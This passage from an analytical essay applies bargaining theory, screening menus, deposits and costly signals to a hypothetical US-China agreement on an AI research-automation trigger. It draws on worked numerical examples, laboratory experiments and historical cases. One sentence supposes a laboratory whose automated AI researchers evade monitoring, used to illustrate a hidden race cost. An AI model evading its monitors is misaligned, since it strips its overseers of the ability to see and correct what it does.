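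Only the ratio of the gap to the joint cost matters, so an analyst doesn't need to put a value on the stake. The gap is easy to misjudge because it measures how much the hidden fact changes the chance of winning, which may be small even when the fact is very uncertain. METR's benchmark estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a leader at 1.1 would win with probability 0.68 and one at 2.9 with probability 0.72, the gap is only 0.04. If each side's cost is 0.1, the follower would then gamble only if q were below 0.17.

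### An agreement that is possible but that nobody chooses

At q = 0.4, with costs of 0.1 each, some agreements would have been certain to prevent a race. Suppose a mediator proposes 0.74 for the leader, whatever the leader says about itself. Both types of leader accept. The follower learns nothing about the leader's type from the proposal, so it expects 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22 from racing and accepts the 0.26 it would keep. But if the follower can make the only offer, it prefers the gamble, which is worth 0.34, and this creates the 40 percent risk of a race.

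The result changes if the leader makes the offer. Both types of leader could demand 0.78, which the follower would be just willing to accept. Alternatively, the weak leader could ask for 0.7 and the strong leader for 0.9, with the follower rejecting 0.9 half the time. The weak leader would gain nothing by asking for 0.9, because it would get 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0.7. But the strong leader would face a race half the time, even though it asked for terms the follower could have accepted.

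If talks continue for further rounds, a follower whose offer of 0.5 is rejected will suspect that the leader is strong and be tempted to improve the offer. A weak leader that expects this will also reject 0.5 and wait. Rejection then informs the follower only if waiting hurts, which it does in an AI race because both sides keep racing in the meantime. The cutoff is therefore a good guide to the follower's temptation but a poor predictor of how an actual negotiation will end.

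### When no procedure can guarantee agreement

Sometimes changing the procedure cannot solve the problem. If a procedure always ends in a deal, nobody can check the leader's claims, and no term burdens one type of leader more than the other, then strong and weak leaders must get the same share on average. If the strong leader got more, the weak leader would imitate it.

That common share has to satisfy the strong leader, so it must be at least the strong leader's chance of winning minus the leader's race cost. It also has to satisfy a follower that still doesn't know which type it faces. The most this follower will concede is the leader's average chance of winning plus the follower's own race cost. Both conditions can hold only if the strong leader's chance exceeds the average by no more than the joint race cost. Since the strong leader's chance exceeds the average by the chance of "weak"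 times the gap, the condition becomes

(chance of weak) × gap ≤ joint race cost.

Now suppose that racing costs each side only 0.02 and that the two types are equally likely. The strong leader will not accept less than 0.78. The follower expects to win with probability 0.3 on average, so its fallback is 0.28 and it will concede at most 0.72. The left side of the inequality is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the right side is 0.04, so no mediator, order of offers or extra round of talks can guarantee a deal. Both sides would prefer a deal to racing if the leader's share were between 0.78 and 0.82 for the strong type, or between 0.58 and 0.62 for the weak type, but the follower doesn't know which type it faces.

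If the follower offers 0.58, the weak leader accepts, so the two sides still avoid the race in half of all cases.

| Race cost to each side | The follower gambles if the chance of "strong" is below | No procedure can guarantee a deal if the chance of "strong" is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | (always possible) |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | (always possible) |

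The gap is 0.2 in every row. If the joint loss from racing is at least that large, a guaranteed deal is possible whatever the odds. When that loss is small, the two cutoffs are nearly equal, so in most cases where a follower wants to gamble, no mediator could have guaranteed a deal.

A trigger with light duties prevents so little of the harm from racing that it can put the parties in the top row even when racing is dangerous. The strong leader may then refuse every offer that the follower could make without ending up worse off than with no deal.

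A negotiator's next step should depend on whether a guaranteed deal is possible. If it is possible but the follower prefers to gamble, a mediator or a different order of offers might be enough. If it is impossible, the negotiator has to change one of the assumptions, using terms that are harder on some types than others, signals that a bluffer would lose too much by sending, or inspections.

### The published theorems

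The best-known result of this kind, from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), concerns a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, the two values are independent, and the ranges of possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale makes sense. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can ensure a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more, if both people must be willing to take part and nobody else puts in money. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, even the best procedure produces no sale when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 0.25.

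The theorem doesn't carry over directly to war, because war always causes losses and both sides know that some settlement would be better. In the trading model, common knowledge that a sale is worthwhile removes the difficulty. If the buyer's value is certainly above 6 and the seller's is certainly below 5, both will always accept a fixed price of 5.50. One might therefore expect states to be able to reach a settlement in the same way.

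Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, showed that whether a bluff prevents agreement depends on what the states are hiding. Their method covers every possible bargaining procedure because it relies on Myerson's revelation principle. The principle states that a mediator could reproduce the outcome of any procedure by asking each side for its private information and applying a fixed rule that gives neither side a reason to lie. If no such mediator could succeed, then no procedure could. Fey and Ramsay also require agreements to be voluntary. A state can reject the final terms and fight, and it can consider what the terms reveal about its opponent before deciding.

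When the states' costs of fighting are private but everyone knows their chances of winning, some procedure with voluntary agreements guarantees peace. An arbitrator can give each side a share equal to its chance of winning, which is at least as good as fighting for both sides as long as neither cost is below zero. If each side's possible costs go all the way down to zero, every procedure that guarantees peace must give each side exactly that share on average, whatever its cost. More generally, a state's expected payoff can depend on its cost only if there is some risk of war.

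This makes private costs less harmful, but they can still prevent agreement. Suppose the leader's chance is known to be 0.7, and its race cost is 0.02 if it isn't worried or 0.18 if it is. Both sides would accept a split of 0.7 to 0.3 in either case. But suppose the follower has a cost of 0.1 and makes the only offer. It can safely offer the leader 0.68, or it can offer 0.52 and risk a race, since only a worried leader would accept that. It will offer 0.52 if it puts the chance of an unworried leader below 0.57.

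Peace is harder to guarantee when strength is private and costs are known. The threshold for the joint cost of war is the sum of two probabilities minus 1, where each is the probability that one state's strongest type would win against an opponent of unknown strength. Fey and Ramsay prove that if the joint cost is below this threshold, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. If the joint cost is at or above it, at least one procedure can, though others may still fail. Here too, any procedure that guarantees peace must give all types of a state the same expected settlement.

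The difference arises because a hidden cost affects only the fallback of the state that hides it, while hidden strength affects both states' fallbacks. If the leader's true chance of winning is 0.8 rather than 0.6, its own fallback is 0.2 higher and the follower's is 0.2 lower. The follower doesn't know its own fallback, because that depends on information the leader is hiding.

Fey and Ramsay's theorems cover types spread over a continuous range, so the inequality for two types is an adaptation, but it has the same form. The strong leader expects to win with probability 0.8, and the follower expects to win with probability 1 minus the leader's average chance. These add up to more than 1, and the excess equals the probability that the leader is weak times the gap between the strong and weak leaders' chances of winning. Fey and Ramsay also work through a one-sided case from a 2003 model by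 William Reed, in which only one country knows the probability of victory. If the leader's chance of winning the AI race is equally likely to be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, a guaranteed deal is impossible in this case when the joint race cost is below 0.1. A follower who makes the only offer will choose one that is sure to be accepted only if the joint cost is at least 0.2. At 0.15, a guaranteed deal is possible, but the follower's best offer is rejected a quarter of the time.

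Jeffrey Banks (1990) studied bargaining in which only one side has private information, as in the example of the leader and the follower. By Fey and Ramsay's account, Banks showed that in every equilibrium of every such game, a stronger informed state gets at least as good a peaceful settlement as a weaker one but also faces at least as high a risk of war. A strong leader is therefore at least as likely to end up racing as a weak one, even though it is telling the truth when it says it is strong. When both sides have private information, only part of this pattern holds. Stronger types still never do worse overall, but they may get worse settlements than weaker types.

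Fey and Ramsay also mention that a third party could pay the two sides enough to make up the shortfall. In the example with costs of 0.02 each, the payment would be 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06 of the stake. It is hard to think of anyone who could pay the United States and China 6 percent of what they think leadership in AI is worth.

### Which case fits AI

AI capability is mostly a matter of strength. If a company has secretly automated more of its research or has a better unreleased model, its country is more likely to win and the other country is less likely to. The harsher theorem therefore applies to most of what a negotiator would want to know about AI research automation. How much a government fears the race is closer to a private cost, and an arbitrator could in principle deal with it by ignoring it.

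The danger of the race is partly shared. A laboratory that has privately watched its automated researchers evade monitoring has learned something about its own race cost and about the cost to a follower building similar systems. The reassuring result about private costs doesn't cover hidden facts of this kind. Revealing such a fact might make the follower more willing to compromise, so the leader has a reason to reveal it, or to invent one.

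Another weakness of the reassuring result in this setting is that it assumes fighting never benefits anyone on balance, whereas a government may think that racing does. If the leader might privately expect a net gain of 0.15 from the race itself while the follower expects to lose 0.1, there may be no deal that both would accept, and neither side can be sure that one exists. This situation is much closer to that of Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller than to that of two states facing a costly war.

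Fey and Ramsay's harsh theorem could be too pessimistic for AI because it assumes that each side's strength is unrelated to the other's. American and Chinese laboratories read many of the same papers and have run into many of the same problems, so each can learn something about the other's progress from its own. This should shrink the gap somewhat, though how much depends on whether both sides would find the secret advances anyway.

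The Russo-Japanese War of 1904, as Fearon describes it, is an example of hidden strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. If "almost certainly" meant 0.9, the two estimates added up to 1.4, and a deal would have been possible only if war cost the two sides together more than 0.4 of the stake. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about their own recently reformed army. The Russians would not have believed a bare claim that the Japanese army was good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for a similar reason.

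### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested the logic of the follower's gamble with small sums of money. In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) had pairs of people divide a sum, the "pie". One player knew its size, and the other knew only how likely each size was. If they failed to agree, which the economists called a strike, they lost the money. In this game, an informed player with a large pie wants to bluff that it is small.

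The theory predicts strikes when the small pie, as a fraction of the large one, is less than the probability that the pie is large. Suppose the pie is $2 or $6 with equal chances. The uninformed player can ask for just under $2 and always get it, or ask for just under $6 and get it half the time. The higher demand is better because it is worth almost $3 on average. If the pie is $4 or $6, the lower demand is better because it is worth almost $4. Forsythe and colleagues compared treatments in which the theory allowed strikes with treatments in which it ruled them out, and found the theory very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. They also found that people differed considerably in altruism and attitude to risk, so a negotiator can't assume that the other side will calculate this way.

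In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) extended the design to six equally likely pies, from $1 to $6. Their 110 subjects, at two California universities, each played 120 rounds with changing partners. In each round, a pair had ten seconds to bargain by moving their offers along a line on a screen. If they didn't agree in time, both got nothing. The two predictions in the table come from two versions of the theory, one that gives priority to avoiding strikes and one that gives priority to splitting the pie equally.

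| Pie | Actual deal rate | Predicted, priority to avoiding strikes | Predicted, priority to equal splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 42% | 40% | 29% |
| $2 | 48% | 60% | 43% |
| $3 | 54% | 80% | 57% |
| $4 | 69% | 100% | 71% |
| $5 | 73% | 100% | 86% |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% |

Players failed to agree in 39 percent of all rounds. Deals became more common as the amount to be divided grew, as the theory predicts. An informed player with only $1 to divide could prove it only by holding out, and often did so until time expired. But neither version of the theory predicted that players would fail to agree 19 percent of the time when the amount was $6.

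Those failures were avoidable in principle. If the uninformed player had asked for 40 cents in every round, every informed player would have done better by accepting than by enduring a strike, whatever the size of the pie. The experiment did not test a situation where such a guaranteed deal is impossible. It also hid the size of the pie rather than either player's strength. Both players knew that they would get nothing without a deal, whereas a follower in an AI race doesn't know what it would get without one. Private information also can't explain every failure. Camerer and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where theory predicted no disagreement, 10 to 20 percent of rounds ended without a deal, often because the players favoured different ideas of fairness.

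Kai Quek tested Fearon's theory more directly. Quek's MIT dissertation, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), set out to specify and test the mechanisms by which rational states might fight. Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) used laboratory experiments to separate the effect of private information from that of the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but adding private information made no significant difference when power was shifting between the players.

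This finding counts against the view that bluffing is the main obstacle to a trigger agreement, since power would be shifting in an AI race too. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and if the commitment problem was already causing a lot of conflict, private information had less room to add to it. The finding is also weak evidence about what private information does when power is stable. It is still consistent with *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's two causes to a race for superintelligence and argues that both add to the risk of a pre-emptive war, commitment problems especially.

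### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

One real negotiation came close to the case in which the side making the offer can see the other side's type. In the summer of 1921, the United States invited the main naval powers to a conference in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. When it opened on 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed limits that worked out to a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The Japanese delegation insisted on 10 to 7, which many Japanese naval officers considered the minimum for defending their home waters.

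The Americans couldn't tell from the talks whether Japan would leave rather than accept a ratio of 10 to 6. But the Cipher Bureau, a secret codebreaking office in New York under Herbert Yardley, was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and America. They were to try for 10 to 6.5, but if that failed they could accept 10 to 6 in return for a guarantee that the powers would not strengthen their bases in the Pacific. Hughes held to 10 to 6. Japan accepted it in mid-December in return for a freeze on new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, and the powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922.

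The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships and Japan 315,000. At a ratio of 10 to 7, Japan would have had 367,500. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

In the two-type example, with costs of 0.1 each and a 40 percent chance that the leader is strong, a follower that gambles expects 0.34. If it could read the leader's telegrams, it would offer 0.7 to a strong leader and 0.5 to a weak one, never race, and expect 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, a gain of 0.08. The leader would be no better off than under the gamble, so all of the benefit from avoiding the race goes to the side that reads the telegrams. This fits the outcome in Washington fairly well, although Japan did get its freeze on fortifications.

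Historians can't know whether the conference would have ended differently without the codebreakers. Hughes had chosen his ratio before Tokyo sent the telegram, and he might have held firm without reading it. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, had his own reasons to want a settlement, since Japan could not afford to outbuild the United States. The case also involved the milder kind of private information. Both navies could count each other's battleships, and the Americans learned from the telegrams how much Japan would give up to avoid a building race. An intercepted instruction could similarly reveal how much a government would concede on an AI trigger, but it would reveal a laboratory's real level of automation only if the government that wrote it knew that level.

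## Offering a choice of terms that a bluffer would answer differently

A follower that can't read the leader's private messages can still learn something about it by offering two sets of terms and seeing which one it takes. Economists call this screening. Car insurers do it when they offer a lower premium to drivers who agree to pay the first part of any claim themselves. Careful drivers are more likely to choose that policy, so the insurer learns something about how well its customers drive without asking them.

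Screening works only if the strong and weak types differ in how much they mind some term. As in the theorems of Fey and Ramsay, a choice between shares alone can't separate the types, because both would take the larger share. The follower therefore has to pair the better terms with something that a weak leader would mind more than a strong one would. This could be a risk of racing, a deposit that the leader might lose, or a duty that is easy only for a leader with highly automated research.

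In the two-type example, the strong leader expects 0.7 from a race and the weak leader expects 0.5. The follower expects 0.1 against a strong leader and 0.3 against a weak one.

### Better terms at the risk of a race

Suppose the follower offers the leader a choice between 0.6 for certain and 0.7 with a one-half chance that the talks break down and the two sides race. A weak leader expects 0.6 from either option, since the risky one gives it 0.7 half the time and 0.5 from racing the other half. A strong leader expects 0.7 from a race, so it would rather race than accept 0.6, but it expects 0.7 from the risky option whether or not the talks break down. If the follower improves both options slightly, weak leaders will take the safe one and strong leaders the risky one.

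The follower now knows which leader it faces, but it gave something up to find out. It keeps 0.4 if the leader is weak. If the leader is strong, it keeps 0.3 when the talks succeed and 0.1 when they fail, or 0.2 on average. If the two types are equally likely, it expects 0.3, the same as it would get from a single offer of either 0.5 or 0.7.

At other odds the menu is worse than the better single offer. Let b be the chance of breakdown and q the chance that the leader is strong. To keep the weak leader from choosing the risky option, the follower must offer it 0.7 − 0.2b for certain, and the follower then expects

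0.3 + 0.2b × (1 − 2q).

If q is below one half, this grows with b, so the follower wants b to be 1, which amounts to a single offer of 0.5. If q is above one half, the follower wants b to be 0, which amounts to a single offer of 0.7. It never gains by choosing a value of b between 0 and 1.

A mediator who wanted to prevent a race might still propose the menu. At q = 0.4, it would cut the risk of a race from 40 to 20 percent and leave the follower only 0.02 worse off. A menu would also help a little when no procedure can guarantee a deal. If racing reduces each side's payoff by only 0.02 and the odds are even, the follower's best single offer leads to a race 50 percent of the time. Offering a choice between 0.62 for certain and 0.78 with an 80 percent chance of breakdown would reduce that to 40 percent.

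However, neither side would want to go through with the breakdown. Once a leader takes the risky option, both sides know that the leader is strong and that a deal at 0.7 would suit them both, so both have reason to skip the draw. A weak leader that expects this will take the risky option too.

Delay is harder to skip, because nobody can give back months that have passed. If a race would decide the stake at an even pace over two years, adjourning the talks for one year has the same effect as a one-half chance of breakdown. The follower could offer 0.6 now, or 0.7 of whatever is still undecided in a year. The two sides might still agree to shorten the wait, but by then the leader would already have lost something by waiting.

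### Holding out when an agreement will last

States often test each other's strength by waiting, without offering a choice of terms. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models two states that must choose between two deals, one favoring each state. Neither gets the benefits of a deal until one gives in. They then have to keep the agreement, and each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats.

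In one version of the model, each state privately knows its yearly loss from having no deal, which is between one and two times the yearly difference between the better deal and the worse one. If both states discount the future by 10 percent a year, a state that loses twice the difference gives in at once, one that loses 1.5 times the difference holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 times the difference holds out for 17. The length of the wait is informative because a state that loses more without a deal gives in sooner.

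Political scientists had generally thought that states cooperate more easily when they care about the distant future, because the threat of retaliation then matters more to them. Fearon agrees that this makes an agreement easier to keep, but finds that it also makes the terms harder to settle. If a state expects the terms to last, winning better ones is worth a longer wait. When both states know each other's losses, the average wait, if they don't settle at once, is

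(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the yearly difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly losses without one, and r is the discount rate. With a difference of 1, losses of 5 each and a discount rate of 10 percent, the average wait is one year, and the states settle within a year 63 percent of the time. If the discount rate is 2 percent, the average wait is five years and they settle within the first year only 18 percent of the time. Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperating will soon run out.

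Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States should not be "cheaply relinquished". Fearon thinks Dulles and President Eisenhower regarded the arms race as costly but expected the Soviet Union to give way first. Another reading is that American officials preferred an arms race to any treaty they could get.

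Trade talks show that a deadline can prompt concessions but does not guarantee agreement. In the Kennedy Round of tariff negotiations, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the authority expired in 1990 without an agreement, Congress extended it, and the new deadline of June 1993 also passed without one. These cases are only illustrations, and Fearon acknowledges that a government's patience is difficult to measure.

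The result also depends on how the states bargain. Fearon notes that theorists have derived the opposite result, known as the Coase conjecture, for talks in which one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them. Under some further conditions, the delay before a deal then shrinks to zero as the sides lose less by waiting. The two-type example of the leader and follower is close to this case. In actual talks between the United States and China, both sides would have secrets and make offers, and models of such talks can again produce long standoffs.

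Making the first trigger agreement short would give both governments less reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose better terms are worth 1 a year to the government that gets them. At a discount rate of 10 percent, they are worth 10 in a permanent agreement but only about 1.8 in one that expires after two years. However, the governments would soon have to bargain again, perhaps from very different positions.

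### Waiting while capability changes every month

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. The share rose by an average of about five percentage points a month. Coding is only part of AI research, and the increase may not have been steady. But if research automation moved at the same rate, triggers at 60 percent and 90 percent would be six months apart. Even a leader that started at 40 percent could pass both during a year's adjournment, so it would already have passed the milestone by the time it had proved its strength.

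The leader's fallback would also change while it waited, and if the fallback improved, the leader might reject the terms it had waited for. The delay would have shown what the leader thought of its position a year earlier.

Rapid progress may not make governments settle quickly. If both think a milestone is six months away, a trigger has little time left to do any good, and Fearon's result about expiring benefits suggests that they should hurry. But a government that expects the winner of the race to stay ahead permanently is bargaining over a lasting benefit, so it may hold out until the last week. Delay seems a poor way to screen for bluffers in these talks, since the side that waits is also racing.

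### A deposit that the leader loses if it was bluffing

The follower can also ask the leader to back its claim with a deposit. Suppose a strong leader has a 0.9 chance of producing a certain result and a weak leader a 0.3 chance. The follower offers a share of 0.733 to a leader that puts down a deposit worth 0.333 of the stake and loses the deposit if the result doesn't appear. The strong leader expects 0.733 − 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.7, and the weak leader expects 0.733 − 0.7 × 0.333 = 0.5. Each expects exactly its fallback, so both will accept if the follower improves the offer very slightly, and there is no race.

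If lost deposits go to the follower, it expects 0.3 from a strong leader and 0.5 from a weak one. At q = 0.4, that averages 0.42, the same as if it could read the leader's instructions. The follower could also offer 0.5 without a deposit, so that a weak leader would never have to put one down.

*On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) traces the theory to Michael Riordan and David Sappington, who in 1988 studied a buyer and a supplier that privately knows its costs. If a later public event is more likely for one kind of supplier than another, the buyer can set a reward and a penalty that leave each kind with no more than it needs to take part. With the numbers above, their formulas give the strong leader 0.033 more than its fallback if it succeeds and 0.3 less if it fails, which is equivalent to a share of 0.733 with a deposit of 0.333.

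The deposit equals the gap between the two fallbacks divided by the difference between the two chances of success. The share equals the strong leader's fallback plus its expected loss on the deposit.

| Strong leader's chance of success | Weak leader's chance of success | Deposit | Share offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.222 | 0.711 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.733 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

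When the result hardly distinguishes the two types, the leader would have to stake as much as the whole contest is worth.

The leader must also hand over the deposit before anyone knows the result. A strong leader that has already lost its deposit through bad luck will stay in the agreement, because it still has a share of 0.733 and would get only 0.7 from racing. If it had only promised to hand over the deposit, it would leave, because staying would give it 0.4 and racing would give it 0.7.

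Even the smallest deposit in the table is more than a fifth of the stake, and no government is likely to put down a fifth of what it thinks leadership in AI is worth. Danau and Vinella show that when there is a limit on what the supplier can lose, the buyer may have to accept inefficient terms. But a small deposit still helps in the two-type example. If the leader can afford a deposit of only 0.2, the follower can offer 0.72 with the deposit or 0.58 without it. A weak leader would expect 0.58 from either, so it gains nothing by bluffing. At q = 0.4 the follower expects 0.372, compared with 0.34 from gambling on a low offer. Any deposit above 0.111 makes the guaranteed deal better for the follower than the gamble.

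The follower can also do without a deposit by tying the leader's share to the result, at 0.7 if the leader succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. A weak leader would accept, with an expected share of 0.56. A strong leader would also accept, but it would leave and race if it failed, which would happen one time in ten. At q = 0.4, the risk of a race would be 4 percent instead of 40, and the follower's expected payoff would be 0.376.

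### Why the deposit should depend on what exists now

Tying the deposit to the trigger itself, as a negotiator might naturally do, would give the leader a reason to automate faster. Suppose the leader says that it will reach 90 percent automation by June, and it gets its deposit back if it does. With a deposit of 0.333, every ten percentage points that it adds to its chance of success are worth 0.033 of the stake, so it would be willing to give up to that much to buy extra chips or skip safety work.

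The deposit would also become worse at separating weak leaders from strong ones. Suppose a weak leader could raise its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 with a crash programme that costs 0.05. It would then expect 0.733 − 0.4 × 0.333 = 0.6 from claiming to be strong, or 0.55 after paying for the programme, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by admitting it was weak. The follower would have given a weak leader the terms meant for a strong one and sped up the research that the agreement was supposed to restrain.

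A test of present ability avoids this. The leader could name models that already exist, seal copies of them, and have them attempt a set of unseen research tasks within, say, two weeks, which is too little time for the leader to become much more automated. If the parties schedule the test six months ahead, it becomes a future milestone again. A leader might prepare for the test before making its claim, so the parties should choose the tasks after the leader seals its models. Whether such a test could reliably distinguish a strong leader from a weak one is a separate problem.

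### Duties that grow with the declared level

Deposits discourage a leader from overstating its progress, but near a milestone a leader may want to understate it to delay its duties. A negotiator can sometimes make these motives offset each other. In the earlier example, a leader at 75 percent automation is thinking of claiming 85 percent to get compensation worth 0.05 of the stake. If its duties reduce its payoff by 0.08 of the stake a year, the follower can require 7.5 extra months of duties from a leader that claims ten points more. The extra duties would cancel the extra compensation, so the leader would gain nothing by exaggerating. Claiming 65 percent would gain it nothing either, because it would lose 0.05 in compensation and save the same amount in duties.

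Economists call this situation countervailing incentives, after Lewis and Sappington's *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (1989). *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) summarises the original example. A regulator sets terms for a firm whose costs it doesn't know, but it knows that firms with a higher cost per unit have lower fixed costs. A firm that exaggerates its cost per unit to get a higher price also implies that its fixed costs are low, which weakens its case for having them covered. Some firms are still tempted to overstate and others to understate, depending on their true costs. The regulator does best to give all firms in a middle range the same terms. Negotiators setting a trigger might likewise use broad bands rather than try to distinguish a laboratory at 72 percent automation from one at 78.

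The duties exactly cancel the gain from exaggeration only if their burden on the leader is estimated correctly. If they lower the leader's payoff by 0.064 a year rather than 0.08, the extra 7.5 months lower it by only 0.04. The leader then gains 0.01 from every ten points of exaggeration and will claim the highest level on the scale. If every type finds the duties equally burdensome, strong and weak leaders still end up with the same net terms, so offering the choice can't help when the strong leader needs more than the follower would concede to a leader of unknown strength.

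A better duty would be easier for a leader whose research really is highly automated. For example, the agreement could require the leader to complete safety research projects for both countries by an early deadline. Suppose each project reduces the leader's payoff by 0.04 of the stake if its research is actually 60 percent automated, 0.02 if 75 percent and 0.01 if 90 percent. A leader that claims 60 percent does no projects and gets nothing extra. One that claims 75 percent must do two projects and gets an extra 0.06, and one that claims 90 percent must do four and gets an extra 0.09. The table shows what each leader gains or loses from each claim.

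| True automation | Claims 60% | Claims 75% | Claims 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| 75% | 0 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 90% | 0 | +0.04 | +0.05 |

Every leader does best by telling the truth, and this holds even if the follower somewhat misjudges the costs. The leader at 75 percent would lose by moving in either direction. Danau and Vinella find that these middle types cause the most difficulty when there are more than two types, because weaker and stronger types may both want to pose as them. They recommend three levels of payment instead of one reward and one penalty. In a trigger agreement, that would mean grading a test as a pass, a partial pass or a failure.

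The same idea works in the two-type example if the duty lowers a strong leader's payoff by 0.05 and a weak leader's by 0.25. The follower offers 0.75 with the duty or 0.5 without it. The strong leader accepts the duty and gets 0.7. A weak leader would get 0.5 either way and takes the terms without the duty, so the 0.25 loss never occurs. At q = 0.4 the follower expects 0.4, plus whatever the research is worth to it. This kind of duty is easier to bear than the full deposit, which a strong leader would actually have to put down.

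It is less certain that negotiators could find a duty with such different costs. A weak leader with a lot of money could hire people to do the projects, and safety research done by AI systems might speed up automation. The parties would have to set a deadline too short for hired researchers to meet and choose projects that gave little help to either side's capability work.

### Writing a menu in trigger terms

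A negotiator can pair each claim with terms that would hurt a leader who made it falsely. Some terms are harder on a strong leader posing as weak, and others on a weak leader posing as strong.

| Term | Which leader it hurts more | Which claim to attach it to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early milestone | One that is already close to it | "We are weak" |
| Long notice before crossing | One that is about to cross | "We are weak" |
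| Long pause soon after signing | One whose research is moving fast | "We are weak" |
| Prompt test of existing models | One without the claimed ability | "We are strong" |
| Research projects with a short deadline | One that still relies on people | "We are strong" |

Notice periods are a promising example. Suppose the trigger is at 90 percent automation and automation rises by five points a month. A leader at 60 percent is about six months away, so it could promise six months' notice with almost no delay to its research. A leader secretly at 85 percent would have to hold its research back for five months to keep the same promise. A government that says it is far from the trigger should therefore be willing to accept a long notice period, and if it refuses, its rival has reason to doubt the claim.

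The menu based on delay would offer the leader a trigger at 75 percent if it signed now, or one at 90 percent if it waited a year. With a deposit, the follower would offer a trigger at 90 percent that binds both countries if the leader first transferred some of its advanced chips to a neutral country and allowed a test of its existing models within two weeks. A government might also place chips in escrow for a different purpose, to show peaceful intent. With graded duties, a higher declared level would bring a later milestone or more compensation, but also more research projects, a longer pause once the leader crossed the milestone, and closer inspection.

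Recent proposals give some idea of realistic values. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly for security. At five points a month, six weeks correspond to about seven points of automation, so a schedule could count pauses in units of that size. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions the delay and proposes principles for AI legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), these include testing and auditing, evaluators inside laboratories with access like an employee's, and a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Amodei's proposals are for legislation, not a treaty, but negotiators could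 borrow outside testing as a lighter level of inspection and resident evaluators as a heavier one.

Inspection is the hardest of these terms to match to a claim. It exposes a leader that has overstated or understated its strength, but an honest strong leader also loses more from it than an honest weak one, because the strong leader has more secrets to lose. If the follower attaches intrusive inspection to a claim of strength, it may have to improve the strong leader's other terms to compensate.

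### Disputed results and what a menu gives away

The theory of deposits assumes that everyone can see the result and that a court could enforce a contract based on it. Two governments would have neither advantage. If the leader's lost deposit goes to the follower, the follower gains 0.333 of the stake by persuading the judges that the leader failed. If it overturns one success in five, the strong leader's chance of being judged successful falls from 0.9 to 0.72. The leader then expects only 0.64 from the deal, so it will race instead, even though it was telling the truth.

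The parties can remove this temptation by sending lost deposits to a third party or destroying them. The follower would then expect about 0.407 instead of 0.42 at q = 0.4, a small loss in exchange for having no stake in the outcome. But the leader would still want to challenge every failure, and the follower might dispute a success to get out of the agreement. The parties would need to choose the judges and the pass mark before the leader decided which terms to take.

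A menu can also reveal private information about the side that proposes it. So far only the leader has had private information, but the follower has some too. Suppose the follower has secretly made an advance that lowers the leader's chance of winning by 0.1. If it then offers a strong leader 0.6 instead of 0.7, the leader may guess that something has happened. If it offers 0.7, the leader may conclude that the follower has made no such advance, and hold out for more. A follower that makes unusually generous offers to avoid a breakdown may also reveal how much it fears the race.

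The follower can hide its position by proposing the same menu regardless of what it knows, but it will sometimes concede more than it needs to. It could also ask a mediator to draft the menu from public evidence. The leader would then learn nothing from the terms, although it could still learn something from whether the follower agreed to them.

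## Sending signals that a bluffer would not copy

A leader can inform the follower first, without waiting for it to design a menu, by doing something that a bluffing state would lose too much by copying. Political scientists call this a costly signal. In trigger talks, the leader might want to convince the follower that the leader's research is highly automated, which is a claim about capability, or that the leader would never use its lead to dominate other countries, which is a claim about intention.

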